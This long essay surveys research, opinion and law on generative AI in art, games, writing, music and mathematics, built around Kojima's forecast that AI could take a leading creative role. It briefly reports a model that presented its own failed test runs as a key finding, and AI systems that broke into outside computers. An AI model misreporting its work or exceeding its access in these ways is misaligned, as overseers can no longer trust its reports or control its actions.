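*PaintCopilot* (2026) tested software that predicts the next brushstrokes as a picture develops. The artist can let it continue, confine it to one area or paint over the result. Ten people used it for two weeks on pictures of their own choosing. Three were professional artists, and the group's drawing experience ranged from none to 26 years. Their ratings for ownership averaged 4.3 out of seven but varied a great deal. One person considered the paintings their own because AI had mostly added texture, while another saw them as influenced by AI and not completely theirs.

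Several participants preferred this to prompting because they could keep painting while AI helped, instead of waiting for a finished picture and then correcting it. They liked it best early on, when they had only a vague idea, and less once they knew what they wanted. One participant stopped it as it painted over the details of a face. Five expected to keep using it, three did not and two were unsure. Nobody rated enjoyment or painted without the software for comparison, so the study is better evidence of how artists fit AI into their trial and error than of whether they had more fun.

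### What professional artists report

Professionals who face AI at work are far more negative about it than the volunteers in most experiments. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists. Most of them strongly opposed using generative AI, for text as well as images. They described pressure to use it from clients, bosses and colleagues, and reported more stress and fewer job opportunities. We can't separate dislike of the activity from fear of losing income in these answers, so an artist might enjoy prompting if it didn't threaten her income.

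*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) is more revealing because it followed Chinese digital painters over several years. In 2023 and 2024, many felt they had to use AI in commercial work, even if they disliked it. Some came to treat it as a helper for early ideas. By 2025 they were talking about their livelihoods and what their work meant. One could now make three pictures a day for almost the same salary, and another said, "I have no meaning anymore". The first painter, like the potter who uses her saved hours to make more bowls, spends the saved time on more work, but someone else made that choice.

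Artists are much more receptive to AI that leaves the drawing to them. *Artly* (2026) tested a tool that comments on an artist's work with 38 digital artists, mostly young but experienced. Many saw AI as a support for the first time. The tool's generated reference images had less effect than its designers expected and seemed to distract from the comments. In *ORIBA* (2025), artists tried a chatbot that plays a character they have invented. Many disliked image generators but were neutral or positive about AI for text, and some said text AI did not affect their creative passion.

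This fits badly with the opposition to text AI that Jiang and colleagues found, most likely because of who took part. People who volunteer to try an AI art tool are probably more open to it than the average illustrator. They can also stop using it when the study ends, unlike an employee whose boss is pressuring her to use it.

### Beginners, prompters and disabled makers

Without AI, someone who can't draw may have no picture at all, so beginners have less to lose by using it. The experiments partly support this. In He's study, students without musical training lost less of their sense of ownership than the others did, and in Hosanagar and Ahn's, weaker writers improved their stories the most. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI raised students' motivation, some of them in comparison with conventional teaching. Those students were mostly using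 AI to learn, with quick feedback and tasks adjusted to their level. That could make a beginner keener to draw, but it isn't evidence that she would enjoy having AI draw for her.

Prompting can also be a skill. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), 50 professional artists and 49 other people used the same image generator, first to copy a picture and then to make one as different from it as they could. The artists did somewhat better at both tasks, so experience with pictures helps even when software makes them.

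Jason Allen, whose AI-generated picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, said he had entered at least 624 prompts to get it. That involved a lot of the trying and failing that Kojima enjoys, although Allen was only judging finished pictures. Whether that is dull is a matter of taste, but Allen voluntarily did it hundreds of times.

Disabled makers may have the most to gain, but there is the least evidence about their enjoyment. In *GenAssist*, Huh, Peng and Pavel (2023) built a system that describes generated images to blind and partially sighted people and checks them against the prompt. Twelve creators tested it, and it made choosing and producing images easier for them. Such creators often have to rely on a sighted helper, so prompting can let them make decisions that someone else used to make. The study examined whether they could do the work, not whether they enjoyed it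 more than other ways of making things.

Kojima's remark about shaping clay describes a pleasure that a potter loses if she can no longer use her hands. AI didn't cause that loss and can't reverse it, but she may still enjoy deciding what the pot should look like.

### Chores and creation

The experiments give some support to Kojima's idea of AI as a janitor. People were happy to let software find a slider or comment on a sketch, but unhappy when it left them only the final decision to accept or reject the result. They felt more ownership when they started the work themselves and when their choices visibly changed it.

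Kojima draws the line between having ideas and carrying them out, but people's enjoyment in the experiments did not divide that way. The writing students were content after handing over the drafting, while the musicians with training minded losing work that other students missed less. A studio could easily find out which tasks its artists regard as chores by asking them before it buys the software.

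Handing chores to AI may also make later work less enjoyable. The tasks in Wu and colleagues' experiments were mostly the kind of office writing that Kojima would gladly hand over, and people still found the next task duller. If the same happens in a studio, an artist who lets AI answer her email might enjoy painting a little less afterwards, although nobody has tested that combination.

Kojima's distinction between working with a musician and ordering a song also raises the question of whether it matters if the partner is a person, which the results so far don't answer. *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, the registration for an online experiment, describes a direct test in which participants design a book cover with either another participant or ChatGPT, then answer questions about intrinsic motivation.

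Most of the evidence comes from students or volunteers who worked for money or course credit on something they would not otherwise have made. They spent minutes on it, whereas Kojima's games take years. The software is also old for late 2026, since ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022 and Stable Diffusion XL from 2023. Newer systems often need fewer corrections, which would make prompting less frustrating but also remove some of the trial and error that may have kept people absorbed.

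The lack of long-term data is the most serious gap, because feelings about AI can change once the novelty wears off. In 2024, the Chinese painters described AI as a useful helper for early ideas. The painter who spoke of having no meaning anymore did so a year later, so a study that ended in 2024 would have missed it.

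## Whether AI can take the leading creative part, and how soon

In all of those experiments, a person had decided what to make before the software did anything. Kojima's forecast is about a time when AI might decide what to make. GamesRadar+ quoted him as expecting things to be fine for five to ten years, or until some time between 2031 and 2036, counting from October 2026. After that, he said, AI might start to play "a key role".

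The phrase "leading creative part" is too vague to test, but we can ask whether an AI system picks the idea, whether it can tell good work from bad, whether people choose what it makes, and whether anybody credits it. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a generated song may find a large audience even though a person wrote the prompt and rejected forty worse versions.

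### Blind tests of prose, poems, pictures and songs

The most thorough blind test concerns prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. They earned $75 a passage and had no time limit. The AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

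The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work, a step known as fine-tuning. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers with no special training compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for the fine-tuned models' style corresponds to AI winning 74% of comparisons, or about three to one, not eight to one. The table gives AI's chance of winning in each case. The figures for the fine-tuned models come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its odds ratios.

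| AI's chance of winning | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' verdict. It seems to have worked largely by removing clichés and other habits that had annoyed them. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. General readers had already liked the prompted prose well enough, though they barely agreed about which passages were better.

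These are remarkable results for models that are now two years old, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could take the creative lead. Every brief specified the events of the scene, which the researchers had taken from a real passage by the author. The AI performed very well at choosing words, rhythm and emphasis for a scene that somebody else had conceived. The human writers also wrote to order, in another person's voice, so the test doesn't show how AI compares with a novelist writing her own book.

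A novel also has to hold together for far longer than 450 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought models would eventually manage this. They put the typical cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text at $81, compared with $25,000 for one of their writers. The $81 excludes the cost of the human steering and editing needed to turn the raw text into a book. They also cited a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

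In tests comparing AI and human work, a person has usually picked the AI's entries. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* describes a 2024 test in which the blogger Scott Alexander showed 50 pictures to about 11,000 readers. The typical reader identified 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The two pictures readers liked best were both made by AI, even among readers who said they loathed AI art. But Alexander had chosen the pictures and avoided AI ones with obvious giveaways, so the results partly reflect his judgment, and judging work is a large part of a creative lead's job.

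For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) used the first poems ChatGPT 3.5 produced in the style of ten famous poets, without selecting the best ones. Their 1,634 participants did slightly worse than chance at telling these from the poets' own work. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI's poems higher, probably because they were easier to understand. Few participants knew much about poetry, and writing accessible imitations of T. S. Eliot is not the same as writing poems nobody had a model for, as Eliot did.

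In music, the French streaming company Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries in 2025, and 97% failed to sort them all correctly into AI and human music. Guessing gives a one in eight chance of getting all three right, so about 12% should have succeeded by luck. Only 3% did, so at least one track must have been especially misleading. Three tracks are also too few to say much about AI music in general.

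Film is the hardest medium to test this way. Viewers can compare two short clips, but a director's work lies mostly in how the parts of a full-length film fit together, so a fair comparison would need two whole films made from the same brief. Until someone funds that comparison, convincing clips are evidence only that AI can shoot a scene.

### Finding an audience

Outside an experiment, readers and listeners often know who made a work, or think they do. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people 30 AI-generated pictures and told them at random that a human or an AI had made each one. People gave higher ratings to the pictures they believed a human had made, and the gap was larger for how profound a picture was and how much it was worth than for how much they liked it. Porter and Machery's readers also rated poems lower when told that AI wrote them.

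People judge a work more harshly when they think AI made it, but people rating work in a laboratory aren't spending their own money. A shopper who would rate a human's romance novel higher may still buy the AI's for a quarter of the price. Chakrabarty and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open, since nobody in their study knew which passages AI had written.

AI-generated music makes up a large share of uploads to the streaming service Deezer but very little of the listening. In January 2025, Deezer estimated that about 10% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated. That share rose to 34%, or 50,000 tracks a day, by November 2025 and to 39% by January 2026. In November, however, AI tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. Deezer judged that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent, with uploaders using bots to play their own tracks and collect royalties.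 If the full 70% were fraudulent, AI music received about 0.15% of listening from real people.

Deezer had stopped recommending AI tracks to its users, so the listening figure partly reflects that policy, and it has probably risen since. Even so, AI tracks made up a third of uploads but only a fraction of one percent of plays, which shows that AI can fill a catalogue without attracting much of an audience. Songs now cost almost nothing to make, but people have no more time to listen to them than before.

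Some AI music has found an audience. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated country singer, reached number one on Billboard's country downloads chart. That took only about 3,000 sales, because few people still buy downloads. A human chose the genre and uploaded the song.

### Choosing the idea

Kojima told hube that AI can only rework what exists. Taken literally, this argument would also rule out human directors as creative leads, since they too work from what they have seen. A better test is whether works become more alike when AI supplies the ideas.

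In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4 and some without. Other people judged the stories with AI ideas to be more original and better written, and the weakest writers gained the most. But those stories also resembled one another more, so each writer had a reason to use the AI's ideas even though doing so made the stories less varied as a group.

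Results from a real art-sharing site are more mixed. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) followed more than 50,000 users and four million works. Artists who took up image generators produced about 25% more, and viewers liked each work more often. Their subjects became less novel on average, though the most novel ones became even more novel. The artists who explored new subjects and filtered the software's output did best, so their choices still mattered.

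The sameness gets much worse when no person is choosing. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator to a model that describes pictures, and used each description as the prompt for the next picture. After a hundred rounds, 700 such runs had drifted towards about a dozen kinds of scene, such as stormy lighthouses and grand interiors, whatever the first prompt had been. Both models are old, and nobody had instructed them to be original. But a studio would get roughly this result if it let AI take over the ideas without giving it a reason to reject obvious ones.

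Ideas that seem original on paper can also disappoint when carried out. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than a hundred hours carrying out one idea from either the model or the experts. When reviewers saw the finished projects, the scores of the AI's ideas fell much further than the experts', and the AI's lead disappeared. A game studio that approves an AI's pitch because it reads well takes the same risk, at a cost of billions of yen, although games differ from research projects.

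### Mathematics, where AI already leads

AI is further along in mathematics than in any art. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 from the hardest open questions in mathematics. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

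Although people had posed the famous questions, it is hard to take seriously the idea that AI was again only carrying out an instruction, as a strict reading of Kojima's distinction would imply. Nearly all the creative work lies in finding the way to the answer, and "Solve this problem" is an even shorter instruction than "please write a song like this". No one would tell a mathematician who solved the Navier–Stokes problem that she had merely carried out the Clay Institute's idea.

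Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that companies treat these problems as a benchmark, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of progress, because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. If AI produces true statements faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians get solutions without gaining the understanding that used to follow.

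The medalists also write that they often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills. They see the trouble in mathematics as part of a wider problem that affects other creative professions, where years of training used to produce both a result and a person who understood it, but AI can now produce the result without the person.

Like Kojima, the medalists hold that people did the work for something besides the result, and that a machine which supplies only the result can make everybody forget what that was. But they do not mention enjoyment. They worry about understanding, which a whole profession shares and passes on, whereas Kojima's pleasure in drawing belongs to the person drawing. They would also reject his concession that someone who only wants a product loses nothing, because they consider an unexplained proof an unfinished product. Players, however, can love a game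 without knowing how anybody made it.

If AI improved enough to explain its proofs so that students could learn from them, that would answer much of the medalists' complaint. The other objection would remain, because an AI that explained its drawings would do nothing for somebody who wanted to draw.

Timothy Gowers (2026), a Fields medalist, comes closer to Kojima in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. He agreed with much of the declaration, but he thinks mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who, like him, seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong.

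He also describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. One case of the theorem says that two whole-number cubes can never add up to another cube, so he looked at the gaps between successive cubes to see why none of them was a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 each time. He found that taking gaps repeatedly leads to a constant for every power, and remembers "happy hours" playing with the numbers. When a teacher later covered the subject, he understood it far better than he otherwise would have.

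This story illustrates both of Kojima's arguments, because the young Gowers enjoyed himself and discovered something he had not been looking for. Euler had proved the case of cubes two centuries earlier, but Gowers did not know that. It is an open question whether he would have spent those hours on the problem if he had known a phone could answer it, although children do still build model kits.

Gowers's group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by working out how people do it. Language models now prove theorems without anyone having worked that out, which has removed one of the group's main motivations. He still thinks it is worth studying how people prove theorems.

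Other critics of the declaration were less sympathetic. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge that nobody mourns now that satellites do the job. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. Nguyen's comparison works better for sailors, who only wanted to know where they were, than for the people who had liked working on longitude.

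Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, accepts the medalists' premise and proposes that universities give new and compelling explanations the kind of credit that proofs of open problems used to earn. Games have nothing quite like this, although Kojima took a small step toward it when he decided to exhibit his weak early drafts.

AI has also received formal credit first in mathematics. OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic names its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Quanta also reports that the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, reserves credit for humans. Being named as an author is the weakest of the four signs of leadership, because the company decides whom to name.

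How far all this applies to games depends on how people judge the work. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones succeeded, but no program can tell whether the third act of *Death Stranding* is moving. Companies can train models on people's ratings, but raters tend to reward what is easy to like, as the poetry readers did.

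### What other directors expect

Several game creators are more pessimistic than Kojima. In a conversation published by the Japanese magazine Famitsu around the start of 2025, Yoko Taro, who directed *NieR: Automata*, said that AI might put all game creators out of work and that in fifty years they might have the status of bards. Kotaro Uchikoshi, who writes mystery adventure games, feared that AI-generated adventures could become the norm. He has more reason to worry than a director who spends two years filming actors, because his genre consists largely of text, which language models handle best.

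Masahiro Sakurai, who created *Super Smash Bros.*, is more welcoming of AI. He said in 2025 that large games take so much work that the industry cannot keep making them this way, and that generative AI was the only effective solution he could think of. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, said the same year that a team of ten might one day build something like *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, with AI writing the dialogue from the team's character outlines. Neither described AI directing a game. In Sweeney's example, the ten people still lead the work, but without the rest of a large staff.

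Others doubt that AI could ever lead. Strauss Zelnick, whose company Take-Two publishes *Grand Theft Auto*, argued in 2025 that AI cannot be creative because it is built from existing data and is therefore backward-looking. This is Kojima's "second brew" argument, except that Kojima allows that things might change in fifty years. Dan Houser, who co-wrote most of the *Grand Theft Auto* series, expects AI to get worse as it trains on a web full of AI text, which he compared to feeding cows to cows. The mathematical results count heavily against Zelnick's argument, since nobody's data contained a solution to Navier–Stokes. Houser's prediction depends on companies failing to filter their training data, and they have every reason to filter it.

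Shigeru Miyamoto of Nintendo gave a more practical reason for holding back from AI. In an answer about AI in 2024, he told the New York Times that when everyone starts going in the same direction, Nintendo would rather go in a different one. If AI ideas make works more alike, a studio could profit from avoiding them, at least until its rivals noticed and did the same.

### Whether five to ten years is about right

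The best recent evidence for a slower change comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), in which the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and marked them by the standard it applies to employees. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but employees would have had to reject or revise every result.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those requiring judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with plenty of examples to follow, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded with information to communicate, while a human designer produced a simple one. In a research task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

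Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described a second round in November in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. The last two habits would make them poor creative leads, and relying on first attempts conflicts with Kojima's account of composing, in which the interesting part is all the versions that fail.

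But the same tests show how soon this argument could stop being true. The best model scored 65% in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November. If Epoch marked both rounds alike, the gap between the leading score and the employee standard shrank by about half in one generation of models. Epoch had already dropped the task of making a basic chart because AI now does it acceptably most of the time. However, Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier requirements first.

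The main argument for a faster change is that people have underestimated AI's progress. Todd, who writes about the subject, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054, but it took 21 months. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

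Todd's examples lean towards mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so they may overstate how fast AI's judgement and taste will improve. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment by now. Still, experts have placed an event thirty years away that then happened in under two, so a director's estimate of ten years gives little assurance that the change is that far off.

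Researchers surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Grace and colleagues, expected AI to write a bestselling book by 2049. In a larger survey by Grace and colleagues in 2023, researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would make a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one. Listeners' trouble with Deezer's three tracks suggests that the song forecast was, if anything, cautious. But both milestones concern the quality of the finished work, not who had the idea for it.

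Kojima's five years look fairly safe for games like his own. A big console game takes four years or more, so a studio that starts one now under a human director will probably still be working with that director in 2030. His ten years look much less safe, because they assume that models will stay poor at judging their own work through several more generations. (His doubt in June that he would live to see AI make art, which Gach reported, is a bolder bet still.)

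Short commercial work is much less protected from AI. A composer of thirty-second tunes for advertisements competes with software that can produce a hundred versions in a morning, and most listeners will never ask who wrote the tune. She can still take the leading creative part by choosing among those versions, as long as she chooses better than the software does.

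## Which rules limit AI in creative work

No law in Japan, the United States or the European Union forbids a studio to let AI choose a game's story, look or music. The existing rules mostly determine who owns the result, who must consent, who gets paid and what customers must be told. In the United States, for example, a composer who picks the best of a hundred AI-generated tunes has taken the creative lead but probably owns no copyright in the tune. GamesRadar+ quoted Kojima's forecast of what happens "if AI remains unrestricted". He didn't say which restrictions he had in mind, and rules like these are the closest thing to them.

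Kojima may instead have meant the pace of development, which is a possible reading of the Chinese transcript. In September, Kansai TV's *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI* (2026) reported that the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, after AI systems had broken into outside computers. They wanted the slowdown for security reasons, so giving illustrators more time would only be a side effect.

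### Copyright in what AI makes

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that a person has copyright in AI output only if they determined enough of its expressive elements (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). They can do this by drawing something that remains visible in the output, or by arranging or modifying what the software made. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the conclusion that, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control".

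According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office demonstrated this with a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. The software determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added a human hand that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The Office didn't think revising the prompt changed anything. It compared this to rolling the dice again, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the software makes them.

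The artist who typed forty words about a courier in a flooded street would therefore own the words but not the picture. If she started from her own sketch and it was visible in the result, she would own what she had drawn. Masking and redrawing can also count as authorship. That same month the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an AI image whose maker had selected areas one by one and had the software refill each. The registration covers only his selection and arrangement of the pieces.

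Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself only as the owner, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. The US Copyright Office refused, and an appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Because Thaler had claimed no human contribution, the case doesn't settle how much a person must contribute for a work to qualify for copyright.

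Japan may be more willing to grant copyright to people who create images by prompting AI. In November 2025, police in Chiba referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors on suspicion of using another person's AI image on the cover of a book he sold. The image's creator told police he had entered more than 20,000 prompts, including detailed instructions and revisions, according to Zotomayor in *Japan’s legal experts think AI-generated images can qualify as copyrighted works*. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs considers the amount and content of the prompts and the number of attempts, and the police concluded that the image was protected by copyright.

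The police view is not a court ruling. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya, 2026) notes that referral to prosecutors is routine in Japan and that no court there had yet found AI output copyrightable. In Italy, a Genoa judge this November denied copyright for work made in a much shorter session, the newsletter article *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports. Jason Allen's prize-winning picture falls between the two cases.

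| Case | Prompts | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genoa, 2026 | 6, in 15 minutes | A court | No proof of authorship |
| Jason Allen, US, 2023 | At least 624 | The Copyright Office | Registration refused, because he would not exclude the AI-made parts |
| Chiba, 2025 | More than 20,000 | The police | Treated as protected; no court ruling |

Japan's first ruling on copyright in AI images may come from a dispute over pictures of hair models. Sai, a company in Osaka, sells these AI images for 1,000 to 25,000 yen, and about 4,000 salons use them. It is suing a salon in Chiba for 26 million yen, alleging that the salon reworked its images with AI. According to Kansai TV, the salon says that the likeness is a coincidence and that AI images have no copyright anyway. At the end of August, Sekiguchi (2026) wrote in *Japanese AI-image copyright fight could bring first court test of human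 creativity* that the dispute was moving through courts in both Tokyo and Osaka.

In 1984, a Japanese court in Kochi remarked that a breeder who produces roosters with beautiful long tails, by crossing them and keeping them in a special way, does not thereby create a copyrighted work. Tamura (2025), in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題*, discusses the case as a guide to how much human involvement the law might require. The breeder resembles a person prompting an AI, since he guides the process, waits and picks the best result, but does not make the feathers himself.

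Kensaku Fukui, a lawyer whom Zotomayor cites, thinks the crucial test is whether the person can specifically anticipate the result when giving the instructions. This test suits Collingwood's joiner, but not someone who works by trial and error, as Kojima likes to. It doesn't apply to a composer who writes all his failed versions himself.

The American copyright rule gives a studio a reason to have people design its hero's face and anything else it hopes to sell as merchandise, but almost no reason to have them paint the backgrounds. Competitors could copy an AI-generated barrel, but the studio would still own the code, the script and the characters its staff designed. The rule slows AI's move into the most valuable creative decisions, but does little for the people whose pleasure in making things is most at risk.

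### Copyright in the training material

Japan also has one of the most permissive laws on AI training. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone copy works for purposes such as data analysis, provided the aim is not for an audience to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the works express. It does not allow copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Rest of World's *Japan’s new AI rules favor copycats over artists, experts say* (2023) described how the government's 2023 guidance on AI images divided people in Japan.

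The limits of the exception are still unclear. In August 2025 the newspapers Asahi and Nikkei and the Yomiuri group sued an American AI search company, each asking for about 2.2 billion yen. Asahi and Nikkei allege that the company ignored the file on their sites used to keep automated software out. According to Tosaki and colleagues, a 2024 government report suggests that ignoring such a measure could count as unreasonable harm.

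In the United States, the question is whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Two federal judges in California sided with AI companies in June 2025, but one of them thought flooding the market with competing AI works could often defeat the defence. Law360's *IP Notebook* still called this theory unsettled in September 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, or about $3,100 a title. Veltman (2026) reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors find this small compared with the threat they see.

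Film studios are pressing a similar case against the image generator Midjourney. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a protocol that requires the company to copy all the images and video it used to train five generations of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). In June a judge also ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to hand over some data on their own use of AI, as Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reported.

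Fear of infringing copyright limits the use of AI to some extent. Nakano (2026), in *AIによるイラスト／キャラクター生成の著作権法上の問題点*, cites a Japanese survey from October 2025 in which about 60% of respondents used image generators at work. About 70% expected to use them more if there were no risk of infringement. But this restraint disappears once somebody sells a fully licensed generator. Illustrators would then get some money for the pictures it was trained on, but it would take over their work just as quickly.

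### Consent, pay and the writers' exception

The American performers' union SAG-AFTRA struck against major game companies for nearly eleven months, largely over AI, and its members ratified a new agreement in July 2025. The strike interrupted filming for Kojima's horror game *OD*. Companies that have signed the agreement must get a performer's consent before using a digital replica (a computer copy of a voice or body), pay for it, and report how they used it. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

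This protects actors' pay and control over their likenesses, and makes replacing them slower and more expensive. It doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it, or cover modellers and painters at companies that have. A performer who agrees to the replica and is paid for it may also still miss acting.

Japanese performers without such a contract have to rely on the courts. Kenjiro Tsuda, the Japanese voice of the hero of *Death Stranding*, sued TikTok's operator to remove videos that he said imitated his voice with AI. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court rejected his claim but accepted that a voice, like a face, is a symbol of a person. It held that the law can protect a voice that attracts customers (KAI-YOU, *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却*, 2026), so another actor may do better with the same argument.

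Hollywood writers won a protection closer to what Kojima cares about. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, a company could not require a writer to use AI, though a writer could choose to use it if the company agreed. A writer who likes making sentences could therefore keep making them. The company could still hire fewer writers, and the contract covered film and television, not the artists who paint game backgrounds.

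### Labels and prizes

Since January 2024, Valve, which runs the PC game shop Steam, has asked developers to declare AI-generated content, and it shows customers much of what they declare. Developers must also promise that the content is legal and explain their safeguards if the game generates material during play. In July 2025, Ichiro Lambe of Totally Human Media counted disclosures on about a fifth of that year's releases. In January 2026, Valve narrowed the form to content that players meet in the game or its marketing. Valve says efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools are not the focus.

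Steam requires a solo developer who ships an AI texture to declare it, but apparently doesn't require the same of a large studio that uses AI to come up with the premise, characters and ending and then has people write and draw everything. People in the industry use AI far more for research and brainstorming than for making assets, so Steam's label covers AI used to produce a game's content but omits most of AI's influence on ideas.

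The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, because its duties to mark AI output and disclose deepfakes don't limit what AI may decide. Since 2 August 2026, makers of generative AI systems have had to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, though an amendment gave systems already on the market until December. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, a realistic imitation of real people, places or events, must disclose it. In an evidently artistic or fictional work, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. An AI double of Kojima in an advertisement might need a notice, but a painted courier in an invented street would not.

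Prizes can have stricter rules because nobody has to enter. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences said in 2025 that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances of an Oscar, but told voters to consider how central a human was to the authorship. For the next awards, it required that humans write the screenplays and perform the roles it honours. This rule is unusual because it reserves creative jobs for people. The Indie Game Awards were stricter still, taking back prizes over a few leftover AI-generated textures.

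The publisher Hayakawa, which runs a Japanese science fiction contest, limits the number of entries instead. Writers may use AI on their own responsibility, but each person may submit only one entry in future, because entries more than doubled in 2026 and passed 1,000 for the first time. Kansai TV also interviewed Kamome Ashizawa, who wrote and submitted 100 stories to literary prizes in three weeks, partly as a warning. Ashizawa has AI propose three concepts, picks one, and has the software create the world and characters and write the text, which takes ten-odd minutes. The text is revised afterwards. Hayakawa's limit saves the judges time but still allows stories written this way.

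### The case against restriction

Most of these rules are harder on small teams than on large ones. A studio with 300 people can avoid Steam's label by having an artist redraw what the software suggested. That isn't an option for the German developer who told GDC that the alternative to using AI was no game at all. Strict licensing of training material would also favor large companies. At $3,100 a title, a library the size of the one in the Anthropic settlement costs $1.5 billion, which a start-up doesn't have. A few rich companies could then sell AI tools to everyone else.

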